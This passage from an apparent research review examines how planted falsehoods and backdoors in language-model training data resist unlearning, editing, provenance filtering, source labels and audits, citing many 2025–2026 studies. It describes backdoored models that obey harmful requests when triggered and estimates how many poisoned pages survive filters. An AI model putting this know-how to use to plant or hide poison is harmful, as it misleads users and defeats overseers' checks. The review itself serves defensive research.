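Unlearning also depends on knowing which documents were false. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods for removing the effects of bad data deteriorate quickly when developers have identified less than 80% of it. Even a complete list may not be enough. In experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, cited in *Position* (2026), the methods had a list made up entirely of poisoned examples and still often failed to remove the poison's effects.

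Gradient ascent, which did so badly in *RESTOR*, does not always damage a model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied it to poisoned summarisation models. On clean examples, their scores fell by less than 0.006 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers ran it for at most 50 steps and went back to an earlier copy of the model if quality dropped too far. These safeguards may explain part of the difference from *RESTOR*, and so may the task, since summarising a text is different from recalling facts.

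Research on direct editing also suggests that a model can retain the truth after a falsehood replaces it in the model's answers. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), researchers changed facts in three models with five editing techniques, then recovered about 80% of the original answers by adding a learned prompt, without changing the edited weights. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues reversed chosen edits while preserving others, as long as the model did not contain too many edits. But Slocum and colleagues found that direct edits mostly fail to produce a belief that the model uses elsewhere, so they are probably easier to reverse than training on thousands of documents.

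### Patterned errors and random ones

The studies that come closest to comparing consistent errors with scattered ones are about classifiers, which sort images or other inputs into categories. The term for consistency in these studies is "regularity". A small mark that always appears with the same wrong label has high regularity because a network can learn the pairing as a rule, while random wrong labels have low regularity because the network can learn them only one by one.

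*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) reports results that favour the consistency view. An existing method trains the network so that a separate group of its units does most of the memorising, then discards that group. This removes random errors but leaves patterned ones, which the network has stored along with its general knowledge. Further training on the remaining data can make the problem worse if that data still contains some of the patterned errors. REM therefore steers the corrupted examples into newly added parameters, which it then deletes. In the paper's experiments, this worked on both kinds of error.

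Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, found nearly the reverse with another method. They trained a corrupted image classifier a little further on new examples of the same corruption, recorded how its weights moved, and then moved them in the opposite direction. This almost eliminated patterned backdoors but repaired only part of the damage from random labels. A shared pattern moves the weights in much the same direction whichever examples contain it, so a developer can find that direction without the original poisoned data. Random errors have little in common, so the method removes less of their effect.

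If a model stores a consistent falsehood as a single unit, the falsehood may therefore be harder to remove by deleting individual memories, but easier to remove as a whole once someone has found it. It is a guess that false stories in language models behave like marks on images.

*RESTOR* contains a rough comparison in a language model. Its ordinary falsehoods were consistent in that each person's false birthplace stayed the same. In another test, Rezaei and colleagues took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with those of five famous people, changing every John to Nelson Mandela, for example. This attached a jumble of unrelated false information to each person. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the correction methods brought it above 33%. The jumbled falsehoods thus resisted correction more than the consistent ones. But they also did much more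 damage to begin with, and the passages differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of consistency alone.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train some models on consistent falsehoods and others on the same amount of scattered ones, then apply the same correction to both. No published study appears to have done this with false claims about the world.

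Krestnikov ran the first half of the experiment, comparing consistent and random errors at equal frequency, but did not then correct the models. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of unlearning that trains a model on invented facts about a real person to displace the true ones. When a program writes each passage independently, the passages contradict each other. Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one and London in another. Nearly half of the pairs of such passages pushed the model's weights in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages. The method also heavily damaged unrelated knowledge, but the damage shrank when the team made the invented facts consistent. So inconsistent falsehoods may harm a model more widely than consistent ones, even if they plant no single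 false belief. But the team used the false text to displace the true facts and did not then try to restore them.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) taught models the same 12 false outcomes either through a bare instruction to answer falsely or through a coherent description of a world in which those outcomes were true. The two versions produced different degrees of misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour beyond the facts themselves. The study did not measure how well the beliefs withstood correction.

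The capital study used careful controls to test how correction affects a repeated falsehood, but it can't show whether correction would have been easier if the false statements had disagreed. Every false statement about a given country named the same wrong city, and no group of models saw Berlin named as France's capital in one sentence and Madrid in the next. The study's two versions differed in whether the true statements remained. The shuffled capitals also had no supporting story to connect them.

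The Vellan Bridge experiment would need at least three groups of models, each trained on the same 40 true pages plus 60 false ones. In the first group, every false page would give a different year. In the second, the false pages would all give 1947 but disagree about the builder, the mayor and the ceremony. In the third, they would agree on every detail. Every group, along with a control group that had seen no false pages, would then be trained on the same additional true pages. Comparing the second group with the third would isolate the effect of consistent supporting details.

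The groups with a single false year would probably start the correction with a stronger false belief, so if more of it remained at the end, that could simply reflect the difference at the start. Researchers could address this by running the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of false pages and once with the numbers adjusted so that every group gives 1931 the same probability before correction. They would also have to add up the probabilities of all the wrong years, as Krestnikov's revised measure does, or they would underestimate how much false belief remained in the scattered group. And they would need to ask about more than the year, because a model has not recovered if it answers "1931" but still names the postwar builder or denies that cars could have crossed the bridge in 1938.

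## Whether provenance filtering can catch consistent falsehoods

Provenance filtering means keeping, weighting or removing training documents according to where they came from. It is attractive against consistent falsehoods because it could keep false pages out of the training data without anyone having to spot an error in the text. But a web address only identifies the site that published a claim and doesn't show where that site got it.

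### Why the text gives little away

A program that compares pages can catch scattered errors fairly easily. If 60 pages give 60 different years for the opening of the Vellan Bridge, at least 59 of them are wrong. But if 60 pages all give the same false year, 1947, and 40 give the true one, comparing the pages reveals the disagreement without showing which group is right. A program that went by the majority would delete the 40 true pages.

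Quality filters score how a page is written, so a fluent falsehood can pass them. Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted comments passed the Olmo 3 filters nearly as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% versus 7.2%).

Searching the corpus for a false statement works only if the developer already knows what to look for, and it can fail even then. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers poisoned pretraining data so that a model learned a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in the data. The aim was to let dataset owners detect whether someone had trained on their data. Nobody has shown that a belief about the world can be planted this indirectly.

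### Twenty sites and one origin

Suppose twenty websites say that the bridge opened in 1947. Suppose also that a site that checked for itself would report 1947 with probability 0.8 if that were the true year, and with probability 0.2 if the true year were 1931. Each independent report then multiplies the odds in favour of 1947 by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The table shows how strongly a reader who started with a 1% belief in 1947 should now believe it.

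| How the twenty sites got the year | Odds multiplied by | Resulting belief in 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty looked it up independently | 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion | Almost 100% |
| Five looked it up and fifteen copied them | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 91% |
| One looked it up and nineteen copied it | 4 | 4% |
| All copied someone who would have written 1947 regardless | 1 | 1% |

Pages that trace back to one origin provide only as much evidence as a single source, however many there are. An adversary's page provides no evidence, because the adversary would have published the same claim whether or not it was true. Counting origins instead of pages therefore limits how much a claim can gain from being copied, but someone still has to judge whether the origin is reliable.

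Counting origins can also reduce the apparent support for true claims. The 40 accurate pages about the bridge might all rely on one county history, in which case a filter that counted origins would find one source on each side. Newsrooms have long followed a similar rule. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that their two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications.

Ordinary training does not count how many independent sources support a claim, since every page that survives the filters adds to the loss. Models that read several documents in a prompt do somewhat better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most models respond to at least some kinds of dependence between sources. But the models also gave weight to a claimed source that nothing in the conversation verified, and earlier work cited in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight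 in Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct evidence.

Telling a model which documents share a source is an imperfect remedy because, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), it can also weaken the effect of evidence that isn't copied. It is more reliable to remove all but one of each group of related reports before the model sees them.

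Provenance filtering can catch consistent falsehoods if someone has recorded which sources share an origin, but web pages rarely come with such a record. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows a method from Islamic scholarship, which grades reports about the Prophet by the chain of people who passed them on. Its software raises the grade of a weak report when an independent chain confirms it. It correctly raised no grades in eight control cases, including one with a shared upstream source. However, the researchers had built those chains themselves, so the software didn't have to discover a hidden connection.

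### Removing copies

Deduplication is the easiest way to stop one source from counting many times, and developers already use it, but it leaves some repetition behind. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted exact copies of sentences from six novels in two open training corpora. One sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared roughly a hundred times in OLMo-mix but only about ten times in The Pile. Across 747 sentences, the counts in the two corpora were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.15). The same repeated claim could therefore have very different weight in models trained on different corpora.

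Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to their pipeline, but it did not change how many planted comments survived. This is unsurprising, because two different articles remain different documents even if the same comment appears below both.

Looser matching could catch rewrites, but it would also remove independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* compared texts using sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, and found that independent reports of an event were nearly as similar to the original as rewrites were. The researchers instead looked for shared names and quotations. That might work well on an elaborate falsehood. If sixty pages quote the same newspaper report about a mayor's speech, and no other source mentions that report, the pages probably have a common origin. The details that make the story convincing would then help reveal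 the connection, but they wouldn't prove the story false.

Deduplication does little harm in a language with plenty of text, but in a small language, where agency reports and translations may make up much of the news, strict deduplication could remove much of the available text. It also doesn't detect when separately written pages agree, or when the false year, the builder and the mayor are consistent with each other.

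### Blocking sites and vetting them

A developer who knows that a site belongs to an influence operation can leave it out, as the developers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network. Blocking a site removes its pages regardless of how they are worded or how well their claims fit together, so it also catches consistent falsehoods that deduplication misses. But the blocklist has to be complete, and an operation can open new sites faster than researchers identify them.

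A site's reputation is also a poor guide to text that outsiders add. A comment under an article in a respected newspaper has the newspaper's address, so a filter that accepts all text from that address will accept the comment too. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive crawls to find newly added text. They tested none of these remedies. Giving less weight to open pages would also affect forums and small community sites, which may hold much of the available text on local subjects.

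An allow-list admits only sites that someone has vetted. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that in DCLM, an open web corpus already filtered for quality, the most common 0.2% of domains supplied 41.6% of the data, and the most common 2% supplied 65.1%. Vetting only the top 2% would be a large but finite job, and it would mean discarding more than a third of the corpus even if every site passed. The discarded data would presumably include most local history sites, most new publications and text in many small languages.

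Graf and colleagues argue that an adversary could supply a larger share of the text in a small language, though they did not measure this. But removing suspect publishers can also remove much of the text available for training. Blocking all state media, for example, would remove 17.8% of web text in Uyghur.

An allow-list is probably the strongest protection against a network of agreeing sites. It fails when a vetted source repeats the falsehood, for instance when a Wikipedia editor summarises a false page in good faith.

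*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides good evidence that filtering can have lasting effects. It filtered dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which then resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens. However, the filter removed text by subject. A developer can decide that a chatbot needs to know nothing about certain weapons, but removing everything about bridges to eliminate falsehoods about them would remove the true pages too.

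### Learning which sources to trust

A developer could tell the model where each page came from and let it learn which sources to rely on, instead of deleting doubtful pages. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave early evidence that models can learn this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person (xyz is Cleopatra), and questions and answers gave facts about the alias (xyz was a queen).

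Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as source labels. Definitions with one label always matched the answers, and definitions with the other never did. The team then trained the model on new definitions without any questions or answers. Nothing in this new text showed which definitions were right, yet the model later relied more on those with the reliable label when answering questions. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs. It was stronger in larger models and weaker with larger training batches.

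When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the labels only 95% reliable, the model relied more on false definitions with the good label than on true definitions with the bad one, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false definitions. A model could therefore accept a falsehood because it came from a source with a good record. In another result, when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a label it had never seen than on those with the good label. The team could not explain this, and it did not happen when they trained on all the text together, but it means that a model may not discount text from an unfamiliar website. They also warned that "consistent-seeming support" from widespread material such as conspiracy theories could poison a model.

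Gao and colleagues tried labels in realistic pretraining. Their method, MeCo, puts the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of training. It omits the names for the last 10% so that the finished model works without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

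When the team replaced every domain with a random string, the score was again 56.7%, so the benefit did not depend on information about a site's reputation. The labels apparently helped by showing which pages came from the same site. But a consistent falsehood spread over sixty sites would have sixty different domain labels. To reveal the common origin, a label would have to name the network behind the sites, which a domain doesn't do.

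Labels also let users steer the model. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site came before each question, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that sounded factual also helped, so the model had partly learned how reliable a name sounds.

### When labels hurt

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labelling training texts can make a model worse when the prompt is short. They generated texts in an artificial language with five levels of grammar and two possible sets of rules at each level, for 32 combinations. For some models, half of the training texts had labels that revealed the rules for one, three or all five levels. At test time, every model had to continue an unlabelled text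 grammatically.

| Levels labelled in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | Prompt of 10 tokens | Prompt of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

A model that can get the rules from a label relies less on inferring them from the text, so when the label is missing, it needs a longer passage to identify the kind of text. This may explain why Gao and colleagues saw gains, since their main tests put five worked examples in every prompt. Real language contains more clues than five artificial tokens, so the loss would presumably be much smaller in practice. Still, a short question such as "When did the Vellan Bridge open?" contains nothing to indicate which kind of source the model should draw on.

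In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether labels help a model keep competing answers apart. They trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts, and posed each question for two countries. The score was the share of questions on which the model shifted towards the right answer for both countries. All the models compared here received the country in the prompt.

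At 1 billion parameters, training with labels raised this score from 6.0% to 7.8%, and at 3 billion from 21.4% to 24.1%, so model size made far more difference than the labels did. If the same method works for true and false accounts, a model might associate 1947 with one group of sites and 1931 with another. But MAPLE's models switched only when the prompt named the place, and few users would name a source when asking about a bridge.

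A model that has learned to rely on a label can be misled when the label is wrong. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with a reward score beside each option, where the high score always marked the right answer. When they moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of the questions, compared with 12–16% for models trained without scores. Telling the models to ignore the score hardly helped. The models answered 72–78% of the questions correctly when no scores were shown, so an ordinary test without scores would not have revealed the problem. The dependence was much weaker when the score was less reliable in training. In a second test, a model followed the score on about 5% of the questions if it had marked the right answer only half the time in training, compared with about 95% if it had always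 been right.

None of these studies planted a falsehood in pretraining and checked whether source labels stopped a model from adopting it, so none shows that labels protect against poisoning. Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of their documents had only a weak effect on belief, which is another reason for caution. A proper test would train models on the 40 true and 60 false pages about the bridge with no labels, with domain labels, and with labels that identified the common origin.

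### Sources that a model can see

Models don't always use information about sources, even when they are given it. *The SMeL Test* gave models documents in the styles of seven sources, ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial texts. Each document included its supposed web address. The test was fairly generous, since the prompts included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

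It had three tasks. In one, the only relevant document was unreliable, so the model was supposed to say it didn't know the answer. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable claim nearly every time. Models did much better in another task, which gave them a reliable document and an unreliable one that disagreed. In the third, they had to write a summary without using facts from the unreliable document.

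Models that reasoned before answering did best, while larger models in the same family often did no better than smaller ones. All of them could identify the better sources when asked, but they didn't always apply that distinction. They also did worse on pairs of real news articles, perhaps because reliable and unreliable articles were written in similar styles. A professional-looking false news site would present the same difficulty.

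The first task resembles a data void. If every available page about the bridge gives 1947, the pages don't disagree, so nothing prompts a comparison. These models were also poor at declining to answer.

The newest models in the test date from 2025, but later ones may not be much better at weighing sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger and newer models had improved at telling true claims from false ones but not at weighing sources by reliability. How far models changed their beliefs had almost no correlation with the source's reliability (0.03) and only a slightly higher one with its popularity (0.07). When the prompt made models rate each source first, the correlation with actual reliability was still only 0.09, but the correlation with their own ratings was 0.46. Much of the problem in this test was therefore that the models misjudged the sources,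 whereas in *The SMeL Test* they ranked the sources correctly and then ignored the ranking.

Explicit warnings that a source is unreliable don't solve this either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models were given a predictor's hint and told how often the predictor was right. Both moved substantially towards the hinted answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which should have made them rule that answer out.

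### Checking claims and tracing answers

The medical knowledge-graph screen of Alber and colleagues checks claims against a trusted reference. This kind of check works no matter how many pages repeat a falsehood, but only on subjects the reference covers, so it helps little in languages with few reference works. It can also miss a false story made mostly of accurate statements, unless the reference records how those statements fit together.

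Another approach starts from a suspicious answer and looks for the training documents behind it. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of method. Some infer the sources from a finished model, while others rely on fingerprints or other markers in the corpus. Markers give more definite results, but a developer has to add them before training.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested provenance inference on documents whose influence they could control. They wrote 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about things that don't exist and continued pretraining nine models on them, along with rewritten versions. They asked questions about the articles and used several methods to rank the documents most likely to support each answer. The corpus included decoys, which were altered articles that kept the subject and style but lacked the facts needed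 for the answer.

The best method, a small network trained to match answers with documents, placed a correct document among its top ten 52.2% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. The figures were 77.2% and 55.7% for plain questions, but 17.7% and 12.0% for indirect questions, which shared few words with the article.

This is useful to an investigator who wants a shortlist, but a real corpus is far larger than this one, and a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. The test also didn't cover consistent falsehoods. It counted a single correct document as a success, but if 60 pages support the same false year, a list of ten can contain at most a sixth of them. Unlearning methods need a much more complete list. An investigator could use the first few pages to find the rest, but that again requires a way to recognise a common origin.

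### Examining the finished model

A buyer or outside auditor usually has no access to the training data and can only examine the model. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 deliberately poisoned models to test how well such examination works. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and most had backdoors that, when triggered, made them obey harmful requests, call dangerous messages safe or write negatively.

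The simplest method, which worked best, was to try about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens and the real trigger in each model's prompts and rank them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated search methods never found it. But the team had put the trigger on the list, so the test measured whether an auditor would recognise it, not whether they would think to try it.

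One attack used no trigger phrase and made models write negatively about Elon Musk when he came up, but otherwise behave normally. The strongest versions succeeded in 55–100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues describe it as the stealthiest attack in the collection, because an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target can't find it by searching for a phrase.

A planted belief about the Vellan Bridge would be hidden in much the same way. Anyone could find it with a direct question, but only if they thought to ask about that bridge. The study did not plant false beliefs, so it is unknown how well its methods would find them.

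Poisoning did leave some traces in ordinary tests. Attacks that changed a model's tone shifted its TruthfulQA score by up to 10 percentage points, usually upwards, so an auditor looking only for falling scores would have missed most of these shifts. Measuring them also required a clean copy of the model with otherwise identical training, which auditors don't have in the study's scenario.

### Counting what gets through

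A filter that catches 99% of planted pages can still leave many in the data if enough were planted. Suppose that one in every 100,000 of the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix is planted. A 99% filter would leave 315 of those 31,500 documents, which is more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor.

The same filter could remove a lot of honest text. If it wrongly removed 0.1% of the other documents, it would delete about 3.15 million, or a hundred for every planted one. Those losses would matter little if they were spread evenly across the web, but provenance filters are likely to remove small and unfamiliar sites most often.

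An adversary can also compensate for a filter by publishing more. Graf and colleagues divide the number of documents an adversary needs by the probability that each one survives. At their estimated rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into a corpus would require attempts on about 190,000 pages. A filter that removed nine in ten of the survivors would raise this to 1.9 million. Such a filter would be a real deterrent, especially if website owners limit automated posting, but it would not set a fixed limit on how many documents an adversary could get through.

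A model's beliefs about a subject probably depend more on the ratio of false to true pages about it than on the number of false pages or their share of the training data. If a filter removes 90% of the false pages about the Vellan Bridge and 90% of the true ones, leaving six false pages and four true ones, the ratio is the same as before. Developers who report a filter's success should therefore state how many planted documents remain, how many legitimate ones were lost, and the ratio of planted to legitimate documents on the subjects most at risk.

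### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check how developers filter their data. Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 publish their data and filters, but *Deep Ignorance* found that many accounts of filtering omit what the developers removed, how much they removed and how they judged the results.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template requires them to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. Developers must also keep documentation on the origin and curation of their data, which regulators can request but the public cannot see.

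Such a summary can show whether a developer used a large, well-known propaganda site. It is much less useful for finding a small campaign, because a site with a few dozen pages would almost certainly be among the 90% of domains that the developer doesn't have to list. It also doesn't show which pages remained after filtering or which sites copied from one another.

More detail would help auditors, but it might also help attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects reveal their sources and filtering tools to everyone, and that nobody has measured how much this helps attackers. Giving independent auditors confidential access to the data would avoid that risk, though the auditors would still need a way to tell which pages share an origin.
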